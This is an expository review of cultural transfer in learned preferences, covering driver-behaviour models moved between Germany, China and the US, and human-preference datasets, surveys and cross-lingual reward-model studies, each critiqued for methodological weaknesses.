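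Inverse reinforcement learning reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with behaviour and inferring the reward that would explain it. For example, if drivers brake early whenever a gap closes, they probably value space highly. A model that has inferred what drivers value can predict what they will do in situations missing from the recordings.

Lu and colleagues split the reward in two. For a situation s and an action a, the model produces a list of 12 numbers, Φ(s, a), that describe the immediate result. It then multiplies each number by a weight from a second list, w, and adds up the products:

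R(s, a) = Φ(s, a) · w

Drivers look further ahead than one step, so the model replaces Φ with Ψ, which adds up the expected results of later steps too. Each step counts for 90% as much as the one before it. The total value of an action is then

Q(s, a) = Ψ(s, a) · w

Lu and colleagues call Ψ the "driving archetype" and assume that drivers everywhere share it. The weights w represent the local culture.

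Suppose the lists had only two entries, progress and spacing. Closing up on the car in front scores 5 for progress and 1 for spacing, and hanging back scores 3 and 4. If both weights are 1, hanging back wins by 7 to 6. If drivers elsewhere give progress a weight of 2 and spacing a weight of 0.5, closing up wins by 10.5 to 8. Each action still leads to the same results, and only their importance to the driver has changed. (The 12 entries in the real model have no such labels, because a neural network learns them from the data.)

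The transfer from Germany to China has three steps:

1. Set all 12 weights to 1 and train the network for Ψ on the full German dataset. Its inputs are the car's speed, its acceleration and its time to collision with vehicles in eight directions, over four successive moments.
2. Freeze the network.
3. Adjust the 12 weights to fit the small Chinese sample.

The method is trained much like an ordinary predictor, despite its name. The model outputs an acceleration, and training reduces the squared difference between this and the recorded acceleration. Refitting the model needs little data because it changes few parameters.

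The first step doesn't make the archetype universal, though, because while the weights are fixed at 1, the network has to fit everything about German driving, including whatever is peculiar to Germany. The refit can then change how much each of the 12 outputs counts, but it can't add a reaction that no German driver showed.

### Does the refit work?

Lu and colleagues also used the German model in China and the United States without refitting it, which they call direct deployment. Accuracy fell most clearly for time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if they kept their current speeds. The next table shows the errors in seconds for 100 random cases from the two countries. The local model is an LSTM, an older type of neural network for sequences.

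| Model | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| German, no refit | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| German, refitted | 1.8 | 0.42 |
| Local LSTM, 80% of local data | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Local LSTM, 30% of local data | 8.0 | 11.4 |

The refit beat a local model trained on about 60 times as much Chinese data, but the local model is of another type, so the comparison does not measure the transfer gap. Even the German model without a refit beat the LSTM trained on 30% of the local data, which suggests that the LSTM was a weak baseline. A fairer baseline would be the new method trained on all the Chinese data. An LSTM trained first on the German data and then on the small Chinese sample would show whether the 12 weights offer any advantage over ordinary further training.

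On other measures, using the model without the refit did little harm. Lu and colleagues divided drivers into three equal groups by their speed and acceleration. The fastest Chinese group averaged 15.1 m/s in the recordings and 15.4 m/s in the predictions, with or without the refit. For American drivers, the overall error in acceleration was slightly smaller without the refit (0.40 m/s² against 0.46 m/s²).

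A more basic problem is that the three datasets contain different traffic. Speeds in the German recordings are mostly between 15 and 45 metres per second, and those in China and the United States between 0 and 25. The Chinese recordings come from a collection made for studying congestion. Lu and colleagues call the slowest third of Chinese drivers "conservative", but these drivers average 2.3 metres per second, or about 8 km/h. On a motorway, that speed indicates a traffic jam, in which even an aggressive driver could go no faster. Some of the differences attributed to culture must therefore be due to congestion. Comparing drivers at similar speeds, as De Cristofaro and colleagues did, would have helped, but Lu and colleagues do not report doing this.

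Several of the error figures are also hard to believe:

- Lu and colleagues follow one car in China and one in the United States in detail. The refitted model's average errors in acceleration are identical for the two cars to four decimal places, at 0.0054 m/s² along the road and 0.0117 across it. The local model's error along the road is also identical, at 0.0532.
- When they compare the overall distributions in China, the error for speed along the road is the same as the error for acceleration along the road (0.00000055 in both cases). The two errors across the road match as well, and so do both pairs for the United States. Speed and acceleration have different units and different ranges, so there is no reason for this.
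- They give the refitted model's speed error over Chinese drivers as 0.004 metres per second, although its average for the fastest third is off by 0.3. An error measured driver by driver could not be so small.

These may be copying mistakes, and the method could still work. Lu and colleagues posted the preprint on 15 April 2025 and revised it three days later. In January 2026, its record showed no correction or journal version. The headline result, a 98.67% reduction in the need for local data, is best treated as unproven until someone repeats the test with a proper local baseline and comparable traffic.

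### What companies have found abroad

Companies that move whole driving systems between countries have far more data than these studies, but they publish much less detail. Their systems also have to recognise signs, obey the rules and control a vehicle, so when one fails abroad, the cause may not be poor prediction of people's behaviour.

Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, tested a model in the United States that had not been trained on any driving on the right. According to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, the model did poorly at first, but improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of American data and 40-fold after 500 hours in total. By then it drove nearly as well as it did in Britain. Much of what it had to learn was local rules and road layouts, such as four-way stops, turning right at a red light and joining a freeway from a short slip road.

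After training on British and American data, the model did three times as well in its first German test as it had in its first American one. Wayve credits the greater variety of its data. That may explain the improvement, but the move to Germany was also easier than the move from Britain to the United States, because Germans and Americans both drive on the right.

EV Magazine also reports an eightfold improvement after 100 hours of data from a new type of vehicle, compared with a fivefold improvement after the first 100 hours in a new country. Without the starting error rates, nobody outside Wayve can tell which change hurt performance more, but a company taking a new car to a new country clearly can't ignore the change of vehicle.

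The later figures from Japan have the same limitation. UKTN (2025) reported that a month of local data doubled the system's score on an internal company metric. EVMagz lists the largest gain after optimisation in each of four countries, from 150% in the United Kingdom to 275% in Japan. Because the system also improved greatly in the United Kingdom, its home country, part of the Japanese gain may have come from general progress.

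Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes taking one model to 90 cities in Europe, North America and Asia without retraining it. The model drove for more than 10,000 hours under human supervision. Wayve's test vehicles had never driven in 62% of the cities, but the company had some data from all but 14% of them (about 13 cities). Its own fleets had collected training data in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo. Wayve gives no error rate or count of how often the supervisors had to step in.

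Wayve has since driven in more than 500 cities. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, a Wayve investor, describes these drives as "zero-shot", meaning that Wayve did not tune the model for a city before driving there. But the training data came from more than 70 countries, so the tour demonstrates pooled training and is little evidence about a model trained in only one country. In a press release carried by Automotive World, Wayve also reports that training on British, American and German data together improved performance in every region more than training on local data alone. Published numbers from De Cristofaro and colleagues and from *Beyond Features* also support pooling.

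Waymo, the American robotaxi operator, has made local preparations for London and Tokyo rather than relying on its experience at home. Its vehicles had driven 170 million miles without a human driver in the United States by April 2026, when Waymo (2026) described its preparations for London. Local professionals had first driven tens of thousands of miles there manually, and the company then trained its system in a simulated London. In Tokyo, drivers from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu had been collecting data for Waymo since April 2025, according to Just Auto. Waymo said in *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027* (2026) that it was still validating the system and needed regulatory approval.

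This caution doesn't show how large the transfer gap is, because a company needs to drive locally to test safety and satisfy regulators even if its model already predicts local drivers well. Waymo has published no comparison of its system in Tokyo or London before and after local training.

*A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* (2025) proposes adapting a general driving model first to a country, using an ideal set of simulated sensors, and then to the sensors of a particular vehicle. The argument for adapting to the country is that a defensive style works well among cautious drivers but much worse among aggressive ones, while the reverse holds for an aggressive style. Experts would rate possible manoeuvres, and a reward model would learn from their ratings what counts as good driving in that country. The paper does not specify how many ratings this would take.

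## Do preference datasets record how people differ?

Until recently, most preference datasets did not record how people differ. A chatbot developer learns only which answers its annotators pick from the ones it shows them, and one widely used early dataset came from about a hundred people and did not record who had picked what. Newer datasets cover thousands of people in several countries. In these, people within a country differ from each other much more than countries differ on average, though an unknown part of the disagreement within countries is chance.

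### Who does the choosing?

For Anthropic's 2022 helpful-harmless dataset, annotators, who were mostly US-based crowdworkers, picked the better of two chatbot answers 169,352 times. Zhang, Milli and colleagues count 115 annotators, 28 of whom did most of the work. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let these workers use their common sense to decide what was helpful or harmless. They argued that this was enough to test whether the training methods worked, but it left open how a chatbot ought to behave, which they thought researchers should not decide alone. They suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could collect such data.

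*BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset about harmful answers, shows how quality control can remove disagreement. Its 70 full-time crowdworkers followed the research team's standards, and the team accepted a batch of labels only if agreement reached 90%. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Some of the rise may reflect fewer careless mistakes, but under this rule annotators also learn to give the label the researchers expect, whatever they think.

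For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes a good answer. Participants wrote their own prompts, often on values or controversial subjects, and rated each of up to four answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Each rating is linked to a profile of the participant, so researchers can check how well a reward model predicts the ratings of people from a given country. The British and American samples roughly match the census by age, gender and ethnicity. But all participants spoke English, and the sample as a whole still leans towards white, Western and educated people.

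Zhang and colleagues built Community Alignment, the largest of the three datasets compared below. They told annotators to rely only on their own opinions and ignore what the company might want.

| | Helpful-harmless | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | unknown | 19 | 67 |
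| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Choices linked to annotators | no | yes | yes |

In each comparison, people choose between two answers in the helpful-harmless data and among four in Community Alignment. A choice among four gives a training method such as DPO three pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

The 2,582 shared prompts are especially useful for studying how people differ, because a situation shift cannot explain different choices on them.

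Community Alignment's annotators live in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, but they are not typical of those countries. They all needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the company that hired them checked their written explanations in English. Of the Indian annotators, 69% are men and 74% are under 35. Half of the French annotators have at least some graduate education. Annotators over 55 needed help by video call to use the software. Zhang and colleagues also provide a subset of 2,215 annotators, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country, but they couldn't balance it by education.

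### Fifteen thousand people and 60 prompts

Zhang and colleagues' survey of the same five countries avoids some of these problems. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each country, representative by age, gender, education and region. Participants read the prompts and answers in their country's main language or, in India, in Hindi or English.

The 60 prompts were everyday requests, such as for a funny wedding toast, a summary of the events of 2020 or a present for a five-year-old niece. Each came with four short answers, all written by Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta. One was the model's default answer. The researchers selected the other three by hand, so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced. Each participant picked one answer for each of 20 prompts.

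For 70% of the prompts, the values came from two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and individual choice. The second runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance, environmental protection and a say in public decisions.

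A traditional answer scored 0, a balanced one 0.5 and a secular one 1. A participant's score was the average of the answers they picked. Survival and self-expression answers produced a second score in the same way. The countries looked very similar. In each one, most people scored near the middle of both scales, with sizeable minorities in all four corners. The two dimensions explain a good deal of the difference between countries in the World Values Survey, but not in this one. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the World Values Survey questions are about God, abortion and national pride, while theirs were about everyday tasks.

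They then gave the prompts to 21 language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other leading models of early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each response by comparing it with the balanced answer that the participants had seen. Its judgements matched the researchers' own labels 80 to 91% of the time, depending on the language and dimension. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular and self-expression values. They varied more in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

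Zhang and colleagues report that the English answers matched only 41% of human preference scores. This is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on each of the two scales. The other 59% were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than any of the models.

The 41% figure excludes every choice of the default answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default was usually secular or self-expressive, so participants often had two such answers to choose from and only one of the opposite kind. That reason is fair, but the exclusion also removes the clearest evidence that many people, especially in the United States, liked what a language model says by default. With the default included, people's scores lean towards self-expression,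 although a sizeable share in every country still lean towards survival values.

Chance also widens the spread of scores. About 14 of the 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions. If an American picked the default for 61% of those, five or six choices remain, or about three for each score. Even if people had no lasting values and picked at random from the three hand-selected answers, scores based on three choices each would have a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, and about 40% of people would score 0.5 or more on both scales. If the lowest-scoring models were near the middle of each scale, the match would also be about 40%.

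People surely do not pick at random, but the 41% figure cannot show how much of the spread comes from lasting differences between people. One way to find out is to split each person's prompts into two halves, score the person on each half, and check whether the scores agree. Community Alignment is better suited to this than the survey because it has many more choices per person.

### Four versions of the same answer

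Preference data can also miss a difference that is real and lasting if none of the candidate responses expresses it. Suppose that an annotator's score for an answer is r = w·v + u, where v is how traditional the answer is, w is how much the annotator values that, and u covers everything else, such as clarity. The score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula is then:

r1 − r2 = w(v1 − v2) + (u1 − u2)

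If both answers are equally secular, v1 − v2 is zero and w has no effect on the choice. A devout annotator and an atheist who care equally about clarity will then be equally likely to choose the first answer. A million more such comparisons would not help estimate w, because every value of w fits them equally well.

Developers usually generate the candidate answers by giving a model the same prompt several times, with some randomness in how it picks each word. When Zhang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four answers began with "Of course!" and most asked what was on the user's mind. Across the models they tested, on average only 15% of these sets of four contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained a survival answer.

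Their alternative is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They ask one model for all four answers at once and tell it that the answers should "represent diverse values". For the procrastination prompt, one answer suggested starting with five minutes of work, while another said that life isn't all about productivity. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentions neither value.

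To test whether this helps training, Zhang and colleagues took the opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidate answers: repeated samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 older models, and negatively correlated answers from the same Llama model. GPT-4o chose the most traditional answer in every set, as an annotator who cared only about tradition would. They repeated this for the other three values and trained two Llama models on the choices. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' answers to new prompts with those of the original models. A win rate of 50% means that training made no difference.

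The table gives the win rates, in percent, for the smaller Llama model after training with DPO.

| Value to learn | Repeated samples, one model | Answers from 21 models | Negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49 | 56 | 81 |
| Secular-rational | 53 | 53 | 70 |
| Survival | 51 | 62 | 81 |
| Self-expression | 68 | 63 | 96 |

Using 21 models instead of one made little difference, because their answers were so alike. In Zhang and colleagues' summary, negatively correlated sampling raised methods that retrain the model from near chance to about 70–90%, but some results were weaker. With group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, the larger model reached only 55% for secular-rational values. With ten examples in the prompt and no retraining, the smaller model reached 43% for survival values, worse than leaving the model unchanged.

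GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the results, so its mistakes could affect both. On 120 hand-labelled comparisons, it was right 86% of the time for the traditional dimension and 78% for the survival dimension. Zhang and colleagues reply that it hardly matters whose preference the labels express, because they were testing whether a consistent preference can be learned from a given set of candidates. The models could learn GPT-4o's preferences from the varied samples but not from the repeated ones.

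This is a good defence of the negative result, but it gives less support to the claim that varied candidates help a model learn what people want. GPT-4o always picked the most traditional answer, whereas most survey participants scored near the middle, so their choices would give a much weaker signal. The experiment also did not ask religious or conservative people whether they liked the retrained model's answers. Zhang and colleagues accept that their positive result is the weaker of the two because they tested it on only two dimensions of value.

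### The same answers, rated by different people

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, compared how different people rated the same answers. They collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people, including 563 in the United States and 525 in Germany. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

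All the prompts were about gender. A small model without safety training wrote the answers, and it was sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person, a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy. The answers therefore covered a wide range of views. The German participants read machine translations that a native speaker had checked.

Ali and colleagues report that men found the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants found them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages are differences in odds, which make the gaps sound larger than they are. If half of the women call an answer toxic, the odds are 1 to 1 for women and 0.82 to 1 for men, which means that about 45% of the men call it toxic. The last column of the next table converts other results in the same way.

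| Groups | Judgement | Odds ratio | If 50% of the second group agree, share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | toxic | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men and women | biased | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives and liberals | emotionally aware | 1.27 | 56% |
| Black and white participants | emotionally aware | 1.44 | 59% |
| Black and white participants | sensitive | 1.58 | 61% |
| Aged 51–60 and 18–30 | helpful | 0.59 | 37% |
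| Germans and Americans | toxic | 0.93 | 48% |
| Germans and Americans | helpful | 0.86 | 46% |

The two German results are not statistically significant, and neither are the German results for the other three judgements. The countries may still differ, though. The margin of error for toxicity runs from an odds ratio of about 0.80 to 1.07, so Germans could differ from Americans as much as men differ from women. Some of the significant results may also be due to chance, because the analysis tested 70 differences, and three or four would pass the usual threshold even if no groups differed. The results for Black participants are strong enough that chance is unlikely to explain them, but the results for conservatives are less certain.

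People in the same group disagreed a great deal. Ali and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For toxicity ratings, alpha was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, 0.39 among liberals, 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among white participants and 0.44 among Black participants. Some of this disagreement may come from people who would give a different rating if asked again.

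Raters disagreed on an answer's score 85% of the time. This is less striking than it sounds, because a 4 and a 5 count as different. Each answer usually had about three raters, and three people choosing at random from five options would disagree 96% of the time.

### Does a less toxic model represent people better?

Ali and colleagues used DPO to train seven small language models on each group's ratings separately. Models trained on women's ratings had toxicity scores 0.035 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on white participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 0.046. The data were limited, since the 138 Black participants provided at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness and the white group's training set was cut to the same size.

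How the researchers combined ratings and set up the scale had larger effects. The table shows how much training on each version of the toxicity data lowered the average score compared with no training.

| Training data | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Every rating, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| Every rating except neutral ones, two-point scale | −0.198 |
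| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater at random | −0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating lowered toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and a five-point scale lowered it 22% more than a two-point one. Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement contains useful information, which majority voting throws away.

The amount of data partly explains the results. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 ratings, while a majority vote leaves one label for each of 1,761 answers and requiring unanimity leaves only about 260 answers. The two-point scale also loses data because it drops neutral ratings. But the amount of data can't explain why averaging, which also gives one label per answer, did almost as well as keeping every rating. An average of 2, 3 and 5 still reflects all three people's ratings. With so few raters and five options, often no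 rating has a majority, and Ali and colleagues broke ties at random. That may be why majority voting barely beat picking one rater.

These scores don't measure how well a model represents anyone. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored both toxicity and emotional awareness. Ali and colleagues checked it against two human experts on 50 responses and found 85% agreement, but they do not report asking the groups in the study to rate the trained models. If men have a higher threshold for calling an answer toxic, a model that represented men well might score higher on toxicity. A model that represents nobody can also score low on toxicity. When Zhang and colleagues trained some of their models too hard with GRPO, the models replied "no" to almost everything, which is unlikely to be scored as toxic.

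Ali and colleagues' results support the claim that training on fuller ratings lowers toxicity as scored by GPT-4o-mini, which is narrower than their conclusion that including more perspectives makes models safer. To test representation, they would have to show women and men answers from both the women's and the men's models and ask each group which they preferred.

Kirk and colleagues came closer to such a test by letting one group choose a language model for everyone else. In each trial, they took the model that a sample of PRISM participants had rated highest on average and checked how other participants had rated it. Samples of only American men tended to choose models that suited the American sample as a whole less well than the models chosen by mixed samples of the same size. When 100 white Americans chose, the average rating across the whole population was higher than when a representative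 100 chose, but non-white participants were worse off.

When American participants saw the best model for the United States alongside three others chosen at random, they picked it 45% of the time. That is above the 25% expected by chance, but they still preferred another model in most cases.

### Between countries and within them

In Zhang and colleagues' survey, Americans picked the default answer 61% of the time and Indians 35%, with the other three countries in between. If all five countries count equally, country explains roughly 3% of the variance in whether someone picks the default for a given prompt. Some of that may not be cultural, since Americans read the original English text and most of the others read translations.

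The remaining 97% includes differences between people, differences between prompts and chance in each choice, which the survey's published figures do not separate. Country would explain a larger share of the variation in people's average behaviour over many prompts than in single choices. For the two value dimensions, the national distributions were so similar that country explains very little. Noise in individual scores does not affect that result, because there were 3,000 people per country, but the excluded defaults could hide some national differences.

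Kirk and colleagues found larger regional differences in which language models people liked. Among 21 models, Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher with participants in Africa than it did overall, and LLaMA-7B ranked seven places lower in Asia. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because rankings from random samples of 100 people varied so much that the top ten models were hard to separate. The ranking also changed between controversial and ordinary conversations, so topics could matter too.

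Differences in what people ask about seem modest. Kirk and colleagues tested whether gender, age, region, ethnicity or religion predicted a conversation's topic, and 11% of the links were statistically significant, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Most clusters of similar prompts (84%) came from people at least as diverse as a random sample. Participants varied widely in how important they thought it was for a model to reflect their values, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26 on a scale from 0 to 100.

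For everyday requests in these five countries, most of the measured variation lies within countries. National differences may well be larger for questions about religion, sexuality or politics, where the World Values Survey finds such differences. PRISM has many conversations about these subjects, but few participants from most countries and almost no data in languages other than English. Community Alignment includes other languages, but its ready-made prompts leave out politics, health and human rights.

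## If a reward model works in another language, does it suit the people who speak it?

A reward model that works in another language doesn't necessarily suit the people who speak it. Reward models trained on English preferences often score well in other languages, and sometimes beat models trained in those languages. But the usual tests are translated from English and keep the original preference labels. A high score in Korean therefore shows that the model can apply the original annotators' preferences to Korean text, but not whether Koreans share them.

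Language is also an imprecise way to define a population. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) sorts cultures by region instead, because English speakers do not share one set of values and a single culture can use several languages.

### English preferences in four other languages

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) make the case for English data in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*. They machine-translated 86,000 preference pairs from five English datasets into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained a separate reward model on each version, starting from two small multilingual language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. To test the reward models, they translated RewardBench, an English collection of paired answers with one answer in each pair marked as better. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model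 ranked correctly.

| Test language | Llama, trained in that language | Llama, trained in English | Qwen, trained in that language | Qwen, trained in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0 | 79.3 | 75.5 | 78.1 |
| Italian | 73.0 | 79.0 | 75.8 | 79.0 |
| Korean | 67.3 | 71.6 | 68.5 | 72.8 |
| Chinese | 65.6 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 72.2 |

The English-trained model scored higher in all eight comparisons, by 2.6 to 6.0 points. However, each score is an average over four categories, and one of them, reasoning, consists of tasks such as mathematics and programming, where the correct answer doesn't depend on who is asking. In Chinese, the English-trained Llama led by 26.7 points in reasoning but trailed by 14.0 in ordinary chat. Without the reasoning category, the Chinese-trained models lead in Chinese by 2.8 points for Llama and 1.8 for Qwen, while the English-trained models still lead in the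 other three languages by 1.4 to 4.9 points.

Hong and colleagues' explanation is that training on English does the least damage to the information about languages already in the base model. They gave each reward model the same passages in five languages and stacked its internal representations, which are lists of numbers, into a matrix. Their measure is the largest singular value of this matrix divided by the sum of all five singular values. It is 0.2 if the representations are spread evenly over five directions and 1 if they all lie along one. The English-trained models stayed closest to the base model on this measure, while the Korean-trained ones moved furthest towards 1. The effect was stronger in Llama, which also lost more from training in the target language.

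This is a correlation across a handful of models, and translation could explain it instead. The English models learned from original text, while the others learned from machine translations. Translation errors would probably do the most harm in code and mathematics, and the Korean and Chinese models fell furthest behind in reasoning. A comparison with preference data originally written in Korean or Chinese would help separate the two explanations, but the study doesn't include one.

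English-trained reward models still lose a lot of accuracy in other languages. The publicly available ArmoRM scored 90.4% on the English test and 69.6% on the Chinese version. Both versions contain the same questions, so the drop must come from the language or the translation. The drop for the driver models in Hong Kong could instead have come from a harder test.

### What a translated answer key leaves out

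In Hong and colleagues' experiment, a change of language is a situation shift, because the model receives different text. The experiment could not reveal a behaviour shift between English and Korean speakers, since no Korean speaker made any of the choices. The Korean-trained model is also not a local model in the sense used so far, because it learned the preferences in the English datasets from Korean text.

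The English-trained Llama's 4.3-point lead over the Spanish-trained one could disappear if Spanish speakers would reverse just 2.2% or so of the test's labels. That is the worst case, in which every reversed label belongs to a pair that the English-trained model got right and the Spanish-trained one got wrong, so each reversal takes a correct answer from the first model and gives one to the second. Random reversals would reduce the lead much less, but we can't tell from the test which case is closer to the truth.

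Better translation doesn't solve this, because even a flawless translation keeps the original choice of which response is better. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) describes M-RewardBench, a version of RewardBench in 22 languages, as professionally translated and checked by humans.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents a method called DIAL that also relies on translated labels. It needs preference pairs in English but only unlabelled text in the target language. The reward model has two outputs: the usual score, trained on the English pairs, and a "critic" that learns to tell English text from, say, Korean text using the model's internal representations. At the same time, the rest of the model learns to make the two languages' representations indistinguishable. If this succeeds, a score learned on English representations should also work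 on Korean ones.

Wu and Choudhury support the method with a bound on the error in the target language:

target error ≤ source error + ½ · K · W

W is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of texts, roughly the least effort needed to rearrange one into the other. K limits how fast the score can change between similar texts. DIAL is designed to reduce both the source error and W.

The bound measures both errors against a single "ground-truth" reward function, so it assumes no behaviour shift. If Koreans prefer different answers, the bound needs a third term for the disagreement. Bringing the representations closer together can't reduce that term. It may even make matters worse, because the language of a prompt is sometimes the only clue to who is asking.

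The experiments used questions from three Reddit forums on law, science and simple explanations, machine-translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese. Averaged over the nine combinations of forum and language, a model trained only on the English pairs was right 62% of the time. DIAL raised this to 66%, the same as a model trained on labelled pairs in the target language, and a model trained on labelled pairs in both languages reached 68%. The English-trained model did worse than the target-language one, the reverse of Hong and colleagues' result. English data therefore has no fixed advantage across base models and kinds of question, which differed between the studies.

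The legal forum is a clear example of the problem with translated labels. A tenant in Seoul needs to know Korean law, but a translated Reddit answer still explains the law where the original poster lived, and its label still records that Reddit users liked it.

A third approach avoids translating the answers. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, take a language model trained with DPO in English and use it as a reward model. It scores an answer in Spanish, Russian, German or French against the English version of the question. Across these four languages and English, its choices matched GPT-4o's 66% of the time, compared with 63% for a reward model trained on real multilingual conversations. This is weak evidence that English preferences are the better guide, because the test used only 100 pairs per language,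 all drawn from pairs the new method had constructed, and the judge was GPT-4o rather than people who speak these languages.

### Nine raters and three cultures

In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers to judge answers to questions about culture. Their dataset has 3,490 questions, mostly about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, and 31,700 answers with human ratings. One question is whether it is bad to give someone a red envelope containing 40 yuan. It may be, because the Chinese word for "four" sounds like "death". Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators rated answers from nine language models for cultural appropriateness on a scale from 1 to 10.

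The researchers then trained four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with DPO, using the best- and worst-rated answers to each question. For comparison, they trained the same models on translations of two general English preference datasets, OpenOrca and UltraFeedback. GPT-4o scored their answers from 1 to 10 by comparing them with a human reference answer. Its scores correlated with native annotators' ratings at 0.93. The table shows the average over the four models.

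| Training data | Arabic | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.84 | 5.27 | 3.46 |
| Translated OpenOrca | 3.99 | 5.11 | 3.25 |
| Translated UltraFeedback | 4.18 | 5.35 | not tested |
| CARE | 4.29 | 5.75 | 3.68 |

CARE beat the better general dataset in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, with less data. OpenOrca had about three times as many pairs as CARE in Arabic, 17 times as many in Japanese, and about a third more in Chinese. The gains depended on the starting model. In Chinese, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 3.78 to 4.89, while Mistral-7B, which started at 3.53, gained less than a tenth of a point.

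The native raters may not explain the result, because the two kinds of training data also cover different subjects. CARE's questions and the test questions are about culture, while most of the general datasets' questions are not. To isolate the effect of the raters, the researchers would have to ask people from elsewhere to rate the same answers to the same cultural questions, then train on those ratings.

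In another experiment, they kept the raters the same and varied the subject. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on pairs about Chinese culture and another on the same number of pairs about foreign cultures, all in Chinese. On questions about Chinese culture, the first model scored 4.87 and the second 4.69. If this was the same test as before, the untrained model scored 3.78, so most of the improvement did not require material about China. The second model may have learned what these raters like in an answer, or just how to answer better in Chinese. In Arabic, the model trained on foreign cultures scored 2.98, below the untrained model's 3.30.

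CARE mainly measures knowledge of a culture rather than the ability to predict what its members prefer. To capture consensus, Guo and colleagues left out controversial subjects, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are justified. Even the questions labelled "opinion" have a model answer. For example, a good answer to whether Chinese people like stinky tofu is that some do and many don't. Annotators agreed much more about whether an answer got their culture right than about whether it was offensive. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.84 and 0.92 when additional annotators rated some of the CARE answers, but below 0.45 for the toxicity ratings that Ali and colleagues collected.

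People can't always answer questions about their own culture. The researchers asked native speakers which of the questions they could answer without looking anything up. Japanese annotators said they could answer 93% of the questions about everyday life in Japan, but only 17% of those about particular people, places and things. GPT-4o scored 8.37 out of 10 on the second kind. A model can apparently answer questions about Japan that many Japanese people can't, but its score doesn't measure which answers they would choose.

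### A test of cultural awareness for reward models

CARE's main experiments train language models directly. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents the closest equivalent for reward models, a benchmark called CARB. The benchmark has 8,576 questions in ten languages, covering everyday knowledge, values, idioms and safety. For each question, the reward model picks the one right answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%.

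Language models wrote the answers to most of the questions with the help of reference material. For the right answer, the material described the culture the question was about. For a wrong answer to a question about China, it might describe American or Mexican customs. Students checked a sample of the answers, using the source texts and translations back into a language they knew. The students did not have to come from the culture in question. Their agreement was 72% on whether the right answers were appropriate and 81% on whether the wrong ones were incorrect.

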